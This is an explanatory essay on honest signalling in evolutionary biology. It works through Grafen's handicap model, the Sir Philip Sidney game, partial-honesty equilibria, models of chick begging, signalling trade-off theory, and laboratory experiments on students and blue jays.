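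The excess can be very small. Grafen later helped extend the model in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, where the trait level that would be best for a male without an audience rises by β for each unit of quality. With the model's other constants set to 1, high-quality males exceed their own best level by an amount that approaches 1/β. When β is 0.5, this excess reduces their fitness by 86% compared with what they would have at their best level with the same rating. The reduction is 12% when β is 2 and only 2% when β is 5. Signals are honest in all three cases, and the paper acknowledges that honest signallers need not bear high costs.

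### Did Grafen model a handicap?

Grafen claimed that males spend more on advertising than they need to, and that persuasive signalling "necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste". Penn and Számadó answer that males need this spending to attract females. The fitness table supports them. A male of quality 0.5 who saved what he spends on advertising would reduce his fitness from 0.139 to 0.100, so the spending is worthwhile for him.

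In one sense, males still waste resources as a group. Suppose their qualities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and females can't see any advertising. Females would rate every male at the average, 0.5, and no male would advertise above the minimum. A male of quality 0.5 would then have a fitness of 0.25, compared with 0.14 with advertising, and a male of quality 0.8 would have 0.40, compared with 0.41. So even the best males gain almost nothing from signalling, and most males lose heavily. The comparison is rough, since more males would survive to compete for the same females. This waste is also a by-product of competition, whereas Zahavi thought that waste made a signal reliable.

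Grafen also wrote that selection favours the signal because it reduces its bearer's fitness, but he corrected himself in the next sentence, saying that it reduces one component of fitness while another rises by more. With that correction, the signal spreads because of the matings it brings, and its cost stops worse males from sending the same signal.

A defender of the title can reply that this was what Zahavi meant by a handicap, and can point to his 1987 remark that a reliable signal is more costly for a cheater. Grafen also seems to have sometimes counted a signal as costly because of what would happen to a cheat. In a 1985 model by the biologist Magnus Enquist, two animals, each weak or strong, exchange cost-free signals before deciding whether to fight. Strong and weak animals give different signals. Grafen still called the strong animals' signal more costly for weak animals, because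 a weak animal that gave it might have to fight a strong opponent.

The reply is only half successful. Grafen's mathematics supports the remark about cheaters, which requires neither waste nor a special kind of selection, but it doesn't support Zahavi's other claim that honest signallers must bear an extra cost.

The argument over the name would matter less if biologists had understood the model in this way. Penn and Számadó say that most of them instead tried to measure what honest animals spend on their signals, often in energy, and that very few tested Grafen's model. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) continue the criticism in *A general signalling theory*, arguing that trade-offs, not costs or handicaps, explain honest signals.

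### When the female pays too

In the basic model, a female loses nothing by choosing a male with a harmful ornament, because she cares about his quality before advertising has harmed him. Grafen worked out a second version with Maynard Smith's objection about handicapped sons in mind, in which females want the male with the best chance of survival after advertising.

He again found an equilibrium, with less advertising. For r = 1 and q₀ = 0.2, the level of advertising becomes √(ln q₀ / ln q). Males of quality 0.5 advertise at 1.52 instead of 1.84 and survive 35% of the time, while males of quality 0.8 advertise at 2.69 instead of 2.98 and survive 55% of the time. In this version a better male is always more likely to survive, however choosy females are, because otherwise females would have no reason to prefer him.

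The economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson reached a less favourable result. Penn and Számadó report that the two economists built a game in which females benefit from a male's chances of surviving after he advertises. The game had a signalling equilibrium only if the females did not bear the cost of the advertising, and the economists concluded that an equilibrium is not guaranteed when females do bear it.

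The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both of Grafen's versions, females form an opinion of a male but don't act on it. Grafen assumes that a higher opinion brings the male more fitness. He acknowledged this weakness, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Olof Leimar had pointed out to him. If advertising kills many males, for instance, females will meet fewer of them and may have to be less choosy, which changes how much a high opinion benefits a male. Nöldeke and Samuelson objected that Grafen had avoided the problem by assuming that the fuller game behind his model has an equilibrium. His second version shows that females could read the signal correctly to their own detriment, but not that they would keep rewarding it.

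Grafen tried to repair the weakness in a companion paper, *Sexual Selection Unhandicapped by the Fisher Process*, where females choose mates and genes determine both sexes' strategies. He concluded that handicaps and Fisher's runaway process could each support sexual selection without the other. But in that model a male's quality comes from his environment, and a female who picks a better male has more offspring, not genetically better ones. The model therefore left open Maynard Smith's question of whether inheriting good genes would make up for inheriting the ornament. Grafen said he and a colleague were working on a version with inherited quality. Almost thirty years later, Penn and Számadó knew of no published version.

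### Survival and matings multiply

The biologist Thomas Getty objected to the conclusion that signals are costlier for worse males. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) explains his argument that the conclusion holds only if costs and benefits add. The conclusion would mean that growing one more eyespot reduces survival less for a good peacock with 100 eyespots than for a poor peacock with the same number. But a male's survival and his matings multiply, because a dead male gets no matings however attractive he was.

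Grafen's own example is multiplicative, and it shows what is right and wrong in the objection. If three males all advertise at 2.98 and each raises his level by 0.1, the male of quality 0.8 loses 1.1 percentage points of survival, the male of quality 0.5 loses 0.9, and the male of quality 0.2 loses 0.1. The best male loses most because the worst male was almost certain to die anyway, yet signalling in this example is perfectly honest.

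The order reverses if we measure each loss as a share of the male's original chance of survival. The best male then loses 2%, the middle one 7% and the worst 15%. Proportions matter here because a male gains from extra advertising only if his matings rise by a larger proportion than his survival falls.

Getty was therefore right about Grafen's verbal summary, but his objection doesn't affect the proof, which uses the ratio −w₁/w₂. Grafen noted in an appendix that his conditions stay the same under any rescaling of fitness that preserves its order. Taking logarithms is one such rescaling and turns the example into ln w = r ln p + a ln q. Costs and benefits now add, and each unit of advertising lowers ln w by −ln q, which is larger for worse males.

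Getty proposed the more general condition that a good male must gain more fitness from an extra eyespot than a poor male with the same number. He saw that this condition was too abstract to show how often it would hold in nature. If only a few special fitness functions met it, honest advertising might depend on coincidence.

### Balancing survival against display

Fromhage and Henshaw argue that no coincidence is needed. In their model, each male divides a stock of resources, R, between display and survival, and better males have more to divide. If display brings him x₁ matings and the rest gives him a survival value of x₂, his fitness is x₁ × x₂. The division is best when moving a little more to either side would raise one factor by the same proportion as it lowered the other.

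In one of their examples, a male who spends u₁ on display gets 1.5u₁ − 0.7u₁² matings, and his survival value is the amount he has left. A male with 1 unit of resources should spend 0.43 on display and a male with 2 units should spend 0.69, so the better male has the larger signal. If fitness were the sum of matings and survival value instead of their product, both males should spend 0.36, and females could not use display to tell which male was better.

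Multiplication matters because a richer male has more left for survival, so the same loss reduces his survival value by a smaller proportion. At these best divisions, the male with 1 unit has 0.57 left for survival and the male with 2 units has 1.31. Moving another 0.1 from survival to display would reduce the first male's survival value by 17% and the second's by only 8%. Grafen needed this differential cost, and it arises even though both males are equally good at turning resources into display.

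Fromhage and Henshaw therefore prefer to describe a signal as a balanced investment, not a handicap. Their description fits a peacock who grows a large train because he has ample resources, and it doesn't imply that selection favours waste. It explains less than Grafen's model does about how females respond, since Fromhage and Henshaw assume that larger signals bring more matings instead of deriving this from what females infer.

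They also identify a case in which honesty can fail. If each extra unit spent on survival brings a much larger return than the one before, the males with the most resources may do best by putting more into survival and less into display. Some of the best males will then have smaller signals than males of middling quality. This happens only if returns accelerate strongly. If they are constant or diminishing, the model guarantees that better males have larger signals.

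## The Sir Philip Sidney game

In 1991 Maynard Smith published a much simpler signalling game than Grafen's. The signal costs every sender the same, but senders differ in how badly they need what the receiver has. He named the game after Sir Philip Sidney, an English poet who lay wounded on a Dutch battlefield and, according to the story, gave his water to another wounded soldier, saying, "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine."

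Natural selection wouldn't favour giving water to a stranger. In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, Maynard Smith says he therefore made the soldier Sidney's brother, giving Sidney a stake in the soldier's survival. Biologists mostly apply the game to young animals begging from their parents.

A donor has one indivisible resource, which it can keep or give to a relative. The donor is certain to survive if it keeps the resource, but its chance of survival falls by d if it gives the resource away. The relative is certain to survive if it gets the resource. Without it, a needy relative's chance of survival falls by a, and a healthy relative's falls by a smaller amount, b. Here b is a loss of survival, not the value of being trusted. Only the relative knows whether it is needy. Before the donor decides, the relative can send a signal that lowers its own chance of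 survival by c, whatever the donor then does. Subtracting the cost keeps the algebra simple, and a multiplicative cost gives similar results.

Each animal's success is its inclusive fitness, here its own survival plus k times the other's, where k is their relatedness. k is one half for a parent and its offspring or for full siblings.

### The range of honest costs

Giving lowers the donor's own chance of survival by d but raises the relative's, which adds ka to the donor's inclusive fitness if the relative is needy and kb if it is healthy. So the donor does best to give to a needy relative if ka is at least d, and to refuse a healthy one if kb is at most d.

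Now suppose donors give only to relatives that signal. A needy relative that signals gains a, pays c, and loses kd because the donor is worse off. It does best to signal if c is no more than a − kd. A healthy relative would gain only b, so it does best to stay silent if c is at least b − kd. Signals are therefore honest if

b − kd ≤ c ≤ a − kd

Take a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and k = 0.5. The donor wants to help a needy relative, because ka is 0.4, but not a healthy one, because kb is 0.15. After allowing for the harm to the donor, the resource is worth 0.7 to a needy relative and 0.2 to a healthy one. Any cost between 0.2 and 0.7 keeps the signal honest. (At exactly 0.2 a healthy relative has nothing to gain or lose by lying, and the calculations below assume that it stays silent.)

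Honesty here rests entirely on a differential benefit, whereas Grafen's worked example relied on a differential cost.

If b is no more than kd, the lower limit on c is zero or less and a free signal is enough. For example, if b is 0.05, a healthy relative would gain 0.05 from the resource but lose 0.1 through the donor, so it would not benefit from deceiving. Maynard Smith called this result obvious but admitted he hadn't thought of it until he worked through the model.

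The two animals disagree only when b lies between kd and d/k, where a healthy relative wants the resource but the donor would rather keep it. If d is 0.2, this range runs from 0.1 to 0.4 for full siblings and from 0.05 to 0.8 for half-siblings, while identical twins have no range of disagreement.

### Honest and worse off

An honest signal can leave both animals worse off than silence. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, compared the honest equilibrium with what happens if relatives never signal and the donor acts on its best guess. Suppose half of all relatives are needy and the signal has the lowest cost that keeps it honest, 0.2. Inclusive fitness is then 1.2 for the relative and 1.275 for the donor. If nobody signals and the donor always gives, it is 1.4 for the relative and 1.3 for the donor.

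The relative loses because the signal lowers its survival when it is needy, and it goes without the resource when it is healthy. The donor loses too, even though honest signals let it keep the resource half the time and raise its own survival from 80% to 90%. They also lower the relative's survival from 100% to 75%, and the donor counts half of that fall, or 12.5 points, which is more than the 10 points it gains.

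Part of the damage comes from the assumption that signalling reduces an honest signaller's fitness as much as a liar's. If the signal reduced a healthy relative's fitness by 0.2 and didn't affect a needy one's, it would be just as honest, and the donor's fitness would be 1.325, higher than if it always gave. The relative's fitness would be 1.3, still below the 1.4 it would have if the donor always gave, because it would go without the resource when healthy.

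A population can nevertheless get stuck at the costly equilibrium. If donors give only to relatives that signal, a needy relative that stays silent gets nothing, and its inclusive fitness falls from 1.2 to 0.7. If relatives signal honestly, a donor that gives to everyone wastes the resource on healthy relatives, and its fitness falls from 1.275 to 1.25. Both would gain, however, if they changed together. As Bergstrom and Lachmann point out, a relative cannot show that it has given up signalling, because a donor that expects signals takes silence to mean good health. AI developers could get stuck similarly if regulators came to expect expensive displays of safety.

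The better outcome is also stable, because when donors always give, a relative that signals loses 0.2 and gets nothing extra. It is therefore hard to see how a population that started without signals would have moved to the signaling equilibrium.

### When the signal is worth its cost

Whether signalling pays depends on how common need is. The table changes only the share of relatives that are needy.

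| Share of relatives that are needy | Donor's best guess without signals | Relative's fitness (honest signals / no signals) | Donor's fitness (honest signals / no signals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Keep | 1.200 / 1.150 | 1.335 / 1.325 |
| 1 in 4 | Give | 1.200 / 1.400 | 1.313 / 1.300 |
| 1 in 2 | Give | 1.200 / 1.400 | 1.275 / 1.300 |

When only one relative in ten is needy, an uninformed donor keeps the resource, and both animals do better with signals because needy relatives then get help. Once more than a fifth are needy, an uninformed donor gives, and the relative does better without signals. The donor still does better with signals as long as fewer than a third are needy. Above that, both do better without them.

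The lowest honest cost is 0.2 in every row because it depends only on what a healthy relative could gain by lying. Bergstrom and Lachmann use this to explain how a signal can cost more than it is worth. If 99 relatives in 100 were needy, all 99 would have to signal at a cost of 0.2 each so that the donor could recognise the one that wasn't, even though that information would be nearly worthless.

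A donor can also lose by signalling in a population where it would otherwise keep the resource. Suppose a is 0.5 instead of 0.8 and one relative in ten is needy. Helping a needy relative lowers the donor's own fitness by 0.2 but gains it 0.25 through relatedness, so the donor helps when it sees a signal. But the signal has already reduced the relative's fitness by 0.2, and the donor bears half of that loss through relatedness. Each exchange therefore leaves the donor 0.05 worse off than if the relative had not signalled and the donor had kept the resource, while the needy relative is 0.2 better off.

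These results also hold with more than two states of need. In 1992 Rufus Johnstone and Grafen published a continuous version, in which each animal's chance of survival without the resource ranges from 0 to 1 and needier relatives send stronger signals. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared its honest equilibrium with guesswork, where the donor considers only its own condition and the average relative's. For full siblings, honest information raises the relative's average payoff by 0.036, but signalling lowers it by 0.063. Guesswork is better for both animals whenever k is below about 0.82, which covers most relationships in nature.

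### Free signals that say less

A year later, the same two biologists, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), showed in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that relatives can often communicate honestly with cost-free signals, and that everyone then does better than with the costly signals in earlier models. The signals have to be vague, like the job applicant's broad description of her ability.

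Suppose relatives come in three equally common kinds, which lose 0.8, 0.3 or 0.05 of their survival without the resource, with d and k as before. A relative wants the resource if it would lose more than 0.1 without it, so if signalling is free, the first two kinds signal and the third doesn't. Those that signal would lose 0.55 on average without the resource, so the donor gives, as it does whenever this average is above 0.4. Neither the relative nor the donor would gain by behaving differently. On average, the relative gains 0.30 and the donor 0.05 compared with the donor never giving. If signalling were costly and only the neediest relatives signalled, these gains would be 0.17 and 0.03.

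The donor can't tell from the free signal which of the two needier kinds it is helping. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives*, a later reply, objects that free signals carry little information, particularly between distant relatives. In the three-kind example, the signal stops working altogether for half-siblings, because the donor would give only if signallers stood to lose at least 0.8 on average, but their average loss would still be only 0.55.

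### Which outcome does evolution reach?

Maynard Smith showed that a population of honest signallers would resist invasion by liars, but this doesn't tell us whether an ordinary population would become honest. Huttegger and Zollman make the same point about stability analyses in general in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*. To find out whether honesty would evolve, one has to start with a mixture of strategies and let the more successful ones spread.

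The same two philosophers did this for the Sidney game in 2010. They used the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy becomes more common when it does better than its population's average and rarer when it does worse. They found that honest signalling and silence were both stable. For some values of a, b and the other quantities, silence was more likely because more of the possible starting mixtures led to it.

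Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, repeated the exercise for 1,000 randomly chosen games in which honest signalling was possible, with 1,000 random starting mixtures for each. In almost half the games, hardly any starting mixtures led to honest signalling. Honest signalling evolved more often when the signal's cost was low, and seldom unless that cost was close to the minimum needed to keep the signal honest.

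We can't infer from these simulations how common honest signalling is in nature, because the costs and benefits real animals face aren't drawn at random. But the simulations do undermine the inference that we should expect to find honest signalling because it is stable. The same problem arises in models that don't involve relatives. Wagner found in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* that separating equilibria were also unlikely to emerge in Spence's education model.

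A more recent simulation, *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), seems to go further. Pairs of software agents learned the game by trial and error over 500 rounds. When relatedness was 0.5 and the cost of giving was high, the relative learned to stay silent in 83% of runs and the donor learned to keep the resource in 97%. When relatedness was 0.8 and the cost of giving was low, the donor learned to give whether or not the relative signalled in 95% of runs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi concluded that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling.

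But in each run the relative was either needy in every round or healthy in every round. A donor can't learn anything from a signal about a condition that never changes, so silence was bound to win. Their theoretical argument has a similar flaw. It compares signalling with silence while holding the donor's response fixed, but relatives in Maynard Smith's game signal to change that response.

### Partly honest signals

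Huttegger and Zollman also found a stable outcome between fully honest signaling and no signaling when the signal's cost is too low to keep everyone honest. In this "hybrid" equilibrium, needy relatives always signal, some healthy ones signal too, and donors respond to only some of the signals.

Suppose the signal costs 0.1, half the lowest honest cost, in the population where one relative in ten is needy. A healthy relative gains 0.2 if it deceives the donor, so it breaks even on signalling if donors respond to half of all signals. Donors break even between giving and keeping if one signaller in five is needy. Out of 100 relatives, all 10 needy ones and 40 of the 90 healthy ones must therefore signal. A donor that sees a signal knows that the relative's chance of being needy is 20% rather than 10%, and a donor that sees none knows that the relative is healthy.

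If more healthy relatives signalled, donors would do better to ignore signals. Healthy relatives would then no longer benefit from signalling, so fewer would signal, and donors would start responding again. In the replicator dynamics, a population with only these strategies circles around the equilibrium without settling on it. Kane and Zollman report that nearby populations containing other strategies evolve towards this cycle.

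They then gave relatives two signals, one that lowered the sender's chance of survival enough to support full honesty and one that lowered it too little. Evolution led to the partly honest equilibrium more often than to the fully honest one in the vast majority of 1,000 random games. Full honesty was more likely only when both signals lowered survival very little. The comparison leaves out games in which an uninformed donor would give, such as the one where half the relatives are needy, because the partly honest equilibrium doesn't exist there.

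*Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) argued that partial honesty explains animal communication at least as plausibly as traditional costly signalling does. Quanta Magazine (2013) reported that partial honesty also solves the problem of signals that leave both sides worse off. In the numerical example, it solves this problem only for the relative, whose fitness is 1.175, compared with 1.15 if nobody signalled. The donor is still worse off, with a fitness of 1.3 instead of 1.325.

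The donor necessarily loses in this equilibrium, because it does no better by responding to signals than by ignoring them, and it bears half the cost of every signal its relatives send. Full honesty at a cost of 0.2 would be better for both animals, with payoffs of 1.2 and 1.335, but evolution may still be more likely to reach partial honesty. Lowering the signal's cost reduces the donor's loss but makes the signal less useful. At a cost of 0.01, donors would respond to only one signal in twenty.

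Partial honesty is hard to recognise in the field because it resembles honest signalling with some random error. Kane and Zollman report that Bergstrom and colleagues suggested looking for variation in whether offspring exaggerate and in how readily parents respond.

### Begging chicks

In 1991, the same year as Maynard Smith's game, the British biologist Charles Godfray published a model in which a chick can vary how intensely it begs and its parent can vary how much food it gives. As in the Sidney game, honesty in his model depends on a differential benefit.

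In a simplified version of the game, a chick with need n gains n ln z from an amount z of food, so each extra mouthful is worth less than the one before, and hungrier chicks gain more from each. Each unit of food reduces the parent's payoff by 1 through its other offspring. These are the chick's full siblings, so the chick counts that loss as only ½. The parent does best by giving z = n, which maximises n ln z − z. The chick would prefer twice as much, z = 2n, which maximises n ln z − z/2.

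If the begging needed to get each extra unit of food lowers the chick's fitness by ½, the chick's fitness becomes n ln z − z/2 − z/2. This is the parent's formula, so the chick now asks for exactly n. Every chick loses the same amount of fitness per unit of food, and hungrier chicks beg more because food is worth more to them.

But an honest chick doesn't have to bear this cost. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom constructed an equilibrium for Godfray's game in which honest signals are free. Számadó and colleagues later applied their general method to the game and found that honest begging could even benefit the chick. In the simplified version, a cost of ½ for each unit a chick requests beyond its real need would be enough, with no cost for the rest. This again requires a differential cost, since the same loud begging would have to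 be free for a starving chick and costly for a well-fed one. The mathematics doesn't show whether real chicks face such a difference.

Field biologists have mostly tried to measure what begging costs. Among the studies that found no substantial cost, Kane and Zollman list John McCarty's 1996 study of the energy nestling songbirds spend on begging. As an example of a high cost, they cite a 1997 study by Susan Leech and Marty Leonard on whether begging attracts predators. Low energy costs led some researchers to doubt that costly signalling explains begging.

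A low cost doesn't refute Maynard Smith's game, though, because the game only requires a cost of at least b − kd, which can be tiny. If b were 0.11 in the numerical example, a signal that lowered survival by 0.01 would be costly enough, and if b were 0.1, the signal could have no cost at all. To tell whether the measured costs are too low, biologists would also have to measure how much a meal improves a well-fed chick's chance of survival and how much giving it away harms the parent's other young.

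## Experiments on the cost of signalling and the cost of cheating

The cost of cheating is hard to measure in the field because honest animals don't incur it. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the cost of each signal for each player and can change the cost of cheating without changing the cost that honest players incur at equilibrium. Critics of the handicap principle predict that honesty in such games will depend on the cost of cheating relative to its benefit, and not on the cost to honest players.

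### Why an honest signal can be free

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, signalling costs a healthy relative exactly as much as a needy one. Peter Hurd in 1995 and Szabolcs Számadó in 1999 studied more general games in which the two costs can differ. Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (2015), set out the conditions for honesty in these games. Write V for what a sender gains if the receiver gives instead of refusing, W for what the receiver gains by giving, k for their relatedness, and C for the extra cost of signalling instead of staying silent. Signals are honest if

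V(high) + kW(high) > C(high) and V(low) + kW(low) < C(low)

and if the receiver does better by giving to high types and refusing low ones. "High" can mean high quality or, as in the Sidney game, great need. In the earlier numerical example of that game, the left-hand sides are 0.7 for a needy relative and 0.2 for a healthy one. The table tries four pairs of costs.

| Signal costs a needy relative | Signal costs a healthy relative | Who signals, if donors give to those that do |
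|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Only needy relatives |
| 0 | 0.25 | Only needy relatives |
| −0.1 | 0.25 | Only needy relatives |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Both |

In the second and third rows, signalling costs honest signallers nothing or even benefits them, so a positive equilibrium cost isn't necessary for honesty. It isn't sufficient either, because a needy relative's cost is 0.25 in both the first and last rows, but in the last row a healthy relative gains a net 0.1 by lying.

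In Maynard Smith's version, needy relatives bear a cost only because he gave needy and non-needy relatives the same cost. Számadó and Penn make the general point that the cost that deters cheats also falls on honest senders only if some constraint links the cost of honest signalling to the cost of cheating. Such links could be common in nature. For example, a loud call may attract hawks to a hungry chick as easily as to a well-fed one.

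In 2001, Lachmann and colleagues extended the result to games where quality varies continuously. They constructed honest equilibria with cost-free signals for both Grafen's and Godfray's games, and recommended that biologists test signalling theory by measuring the cost of departing from equilibrium.

In 2023, Számadó and colleagues turned such examples into a general method. They first work out how much a receiver would give to a sender whose quality it knew, then find a trade-off term that makes the sender want exactly that amount. When costs and benefits are added together, the term is the series in the introduction, where D, the amount an honest sender gains or loses by signalling, can take any value.

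The method also covers games like Grafen's, where survival and matings multiply. The sender's fitness is then B × T, and near the honest request ẑ

T = D − D(B′/B)(z − ẑ) − …

D now appears in the later terms too, but only because the deterrent has to be proportional. Suppose a male could get 10% more matings by exaggerating slightly. Exaggerating doesn't benefit him if it reduces his chance of survival by more than about 9%, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. This holds whether his honest signal leaves that chance at 50%, lowers it to 40% or raises it to 60%.

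Since the mathematics allows any value of D, it doesn't predict that real signals will be free. Grafen's positive costs came partly from the further assumptions that stronger signals cost more and that the lowest-quality senders pay nothing. Számadó and colleagues accept that these assumptions may be realistic for some animals. They also point out that in their own solutions, signal strength can rise with quality and then fall, in which case the receiver can't tell apart two senders of different quality who give the same signal, even though the equilibrium is honest by the model's definition.

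*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* offers some simulation evidence that cost-free honest signals can survive in an evolving population. Cooperating microbes gave off a baseline signal at no cost, while liars incurred a cost to produce it. Mutation could create liars at any time, but they persisted only where signalling cost very little and responding cost little, and even there they were extremely rare. However, the simulation assumes the difference in cost between cooperators and liars and doesn't explain how it would arise.

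### Trade-offs instead of costs

In their 2025 paper, Számadó and colleagues propose replacing both the handicap principle and "costly signalling" with signalling trade-off theory. Two quantities trade off when one can't increase without the other decreasing. A peacock's matings and his survival are both benefits, but they trade off if a larger train increases his matings and reduces his chance of survival. A trade-off is condition-dependent if its terms, which Számadó and colleagues compare to an exchange rate, are better for some animals than for others. In Grafen's worked example, a better male gave up a smaller share of his survival chances for the same increase in matings.

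The theory also covers deception, which Zahavi largely ignored. If a toxic butterfly and an edible one face the same trade-off in growing a wing pattern, both can grow it, and the edible one's pattern deceives predators. An animal that will probably die soon has little future survival to lose, so it may display as vigorously as a healthy one. Biologists call this terminal investment, and many studies, though not all, have found it. Számadó and colleagues predict that dishonest signals will be just as costly as honest ones, so measuring cost would not tell them apart.

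Jay Biernaskie, Alan Grafen and Jennifer Perry had already written in 2014 that the fundamental part of costly signalling theory was the potential cost of faking a signal, including any cost imposed by other animals. On that reading, the theory never required honest animals to bear a high cost. Számadó and colleagues reply that a cost deters a cheat only if it exceeds the benefit of cheating. This is right, but Hurd's and Spence's conditions already include this comparison. The new theory's main contributions are its account of deception and its advice to measure benefits as well as costs.

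The breadth of the trade-off account is a weakness. Számadó and colleagues expect to find condition-dependent trade-offs in every honest communication system, and they count physical constraints and punishment as trade-offs. They also accept that trade-offs may be hard to see, as in human gossip, so a biologist who finds none can always suppose that one is hidden. Supporters of the handicap principle defended it similarly, suggesting that studies that found no cost had looked for the wrong kind. It would be fairer to specify the trade-offs in advance and then test whether honesty follows.

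### The Budapest experiment

Számadó and colleagues ran such a test with 196 students at Corvinus University in Budapest between January 2018 and January 2019. The students played over a computer network in sessions of 12, 16 or 20. In each round, the computer assigned half of them to be senders and half to be receivers, and made half of the senders high-quality and half low-quality. A sender chose one of two meaningless signs, such as a pair of slashes or a circle. The receiver saw the sign but not the sender's type, and decided whether to hand over a resource.

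Every sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned 1,200 for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one, and nothing for a mistake. After each round, the players learned the sender's type and the computer reshuffled the groups and roles. Each game lasted 20 rounds. At the end of the session, the students received 1,000 forints for attending, plus their earnings from one round picked at random.

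The game had nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of trade-off and three equilibrium costs. Participants played three versions in each session. The table gives the prices in forints when an honest strong signal costs a high-quality sender 100. A negative price is a payment to the sender.

| Trade-off | Low-quality sender pays (weak / strong) | High-quality sender pays (weak / strong) | Extra cost of the strong signal (low / high) |
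|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Uniform | 0 / 1,500 | −1,400 / 100 | 1,500 / 1,500 |
| Harsher for the low type | 0 / 1,500 | −100 / 100 | 1,500 / 200 |

The experimenters lowered both of the high-quality sender's prices by 100 to make the honest signal free, and by 200 to make it profitable. Neither change affects the extra cost in the last column. Game theory predicts that players will be honest only in the third row, whatever the equilibrium cost, because that is the only row where the strong signal is worth its extra cost to one type of sender but not to the other. Számadó and colleagues took the handicap principle to predict honesty whenever honest senders paid 100, whatever the trade-off.

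| Versions of the game | Honest signals | Receivers who followed the signal | Receivers who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Uniform trade-off | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Harsher for the low type | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| Honest sender receives 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Honest signal is free | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Honest sender pays 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The trade-off had a large and highly significant effect on honesty, while the equilibrium cost had almost none (p = 0.09). Honesty was greatest when low-quality senders faced the harsher trade-off and honest senders received money for their signal. By the last rounds with that trade-off, about 65% of high-quality senders gave the strong signal and over 90% of low-quality senders gave the weak one.

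Even under the harsher trade-off, receivers were right only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If they had given after every strong signal and refused after every weak one, they would have been right 71% of the time, the same as the share of honest signals. Instead, they gave after about 80% of strong signals and 36% of weak ones.

Those habits also reduced the reward for honesty. If receivers had trusted only strong signals, a high-quality sender would have gained 1,000 forints by sending one: the 1,200-forint prize minus the extra cost of 200. In practice, the strong signal raised the sender's chance of winning the prize by only 44 percentage points, which was worth about 530 forints, or about 330 after the extra cost. This may be one reason a third of high-quality senders were still sending the weak signal at the end.

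Incentives can't explain everything the students did. Under the uniform trade-off, high-quality senders used the strong signal more often than low-quality ones, although it meant giving up 1,500 forints for a chance at 1,200. Even with no trade-off, groups began to form their own conventions about which sign meant high quality, but receivers did no better than chance. Számadó and colleagues suggest that players may have favoured honesty because they took turns as receivers, or because some people dislike lying, but neither reason need apply to animals.

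### Was it a fair test of the handicap principle?

The experimenters varied the equilibrium cost by only 200 forints, a sixth of the prize, but varied the extra cost of the strong signal to a low-quality sender from nothing to 1,500. Their results therefore don't show that a much larger equilibrium cost would also have had no effect on the students. In theory it would have none as long as the sender had to pay it for either signal, but real players might respond differently to heavy losses.

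Zahavi could also have objected to the prediction attributed to him. In the first row of the price table, a high-quality sender pays 100 for either sign and a low-quality sender pays nothing. By 1987 Zahavi held that a reliable signal costs a cheater more than it costs an honest animal, so he had no reason to expect honesty under these prices. The experiment refutes the simpler claim that cost makes signals honest, which many biologists took from him, but this row doesn't test his more careful claim.

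The second row is a better test of that statement. Both types of sender there sacrifice 1,500 to send the strong signal. It costs a low-quality sender 1,500, while a high-quality sender pays only 100 but also gives up the 1,400 they would have been paid for sending the weak signal. This equal sacrifice gives no reason to expect honesty, although anyone who compared only the prices of the strong signal would have expected it. In the uniform versions taken together, receivers did no better than chance.

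### Blue jays that paid in flights

Before the Budapest experiment, Polnaszek and Stephens tested signal costs on blue jays in *Why not lie?* (2014). They put two birds in adjacent cages and trained them to play as sender and receiver. Red lights visible only to the sender showed whether the game's state was "true" or "false". The sender then hopped onto a signalling perch or a silent one, and the receiver chose a perch in response. Food pellets were the reward.

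In some games, both birds got food when the receiver's choice matched the state. In others, the sender did better if the receiver acted as though a particular state held, whether or not it did. The experimenters set the cost of signalling by making the sender fly back and forth between perches before it could signal.

When the birds' interests matched, senders were honest whether the cost of signalling was low or high. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if the cost was low and were more honest if they had to fly more to signal. Receivers followed the signals more often when they were reliable. Polnaszek and Stephens concluded that this was the first experimental evidence that costs stabilise honesty, and presented it as support for the handicap principle.

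Számadó and Penn admired the experiment but disputed this reading. Suppose the receiver's "true" response is worth 1 to the sender in the true state and nothing else is. In the false state, the sender gets a if the receiver responds as though the state were true and b if it doesn't. If the signal costs c in both states, the sender should be honest when

a − b < c < 1

For unrelated birds, this is again the Sidney condition, in which the signal costs an honest sender and a liar the same and honesty depends on a difference in benefit. Adding flights raised the equilibrium cost and the cost of cheating together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the birds honest. The honest jays bore a cost because of how the experimenters designed the game. Számadó and Penn point out that if the experimenters had imposed flights only in the false state, theory would predict just as much honesty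 with no cost to honest senders.

The results with matching interests also count against Zahavi's view that all reliable signals need a cost. The cost of the flights worked even though receivers couldn't see them, because it changed what the sender wanted to do. This counts against his view that an animal proves its reliability by visible waste.

Two of the other objections are weaker. Számadó and Penn object that the experiment didn't separate the cost of transmitting a signal from any extra cost that keeps it honest. Nobody knows how to separate the two for a cricket's song, but the jays' flights were plainly an extra cost, since a bird can hop onto a perch without them. They also suggest that the flights made the signal an index, because the birds couldn't avoid them. But a jay in the false state could still give the signal if it flew enough, so the signal wasn't an index.

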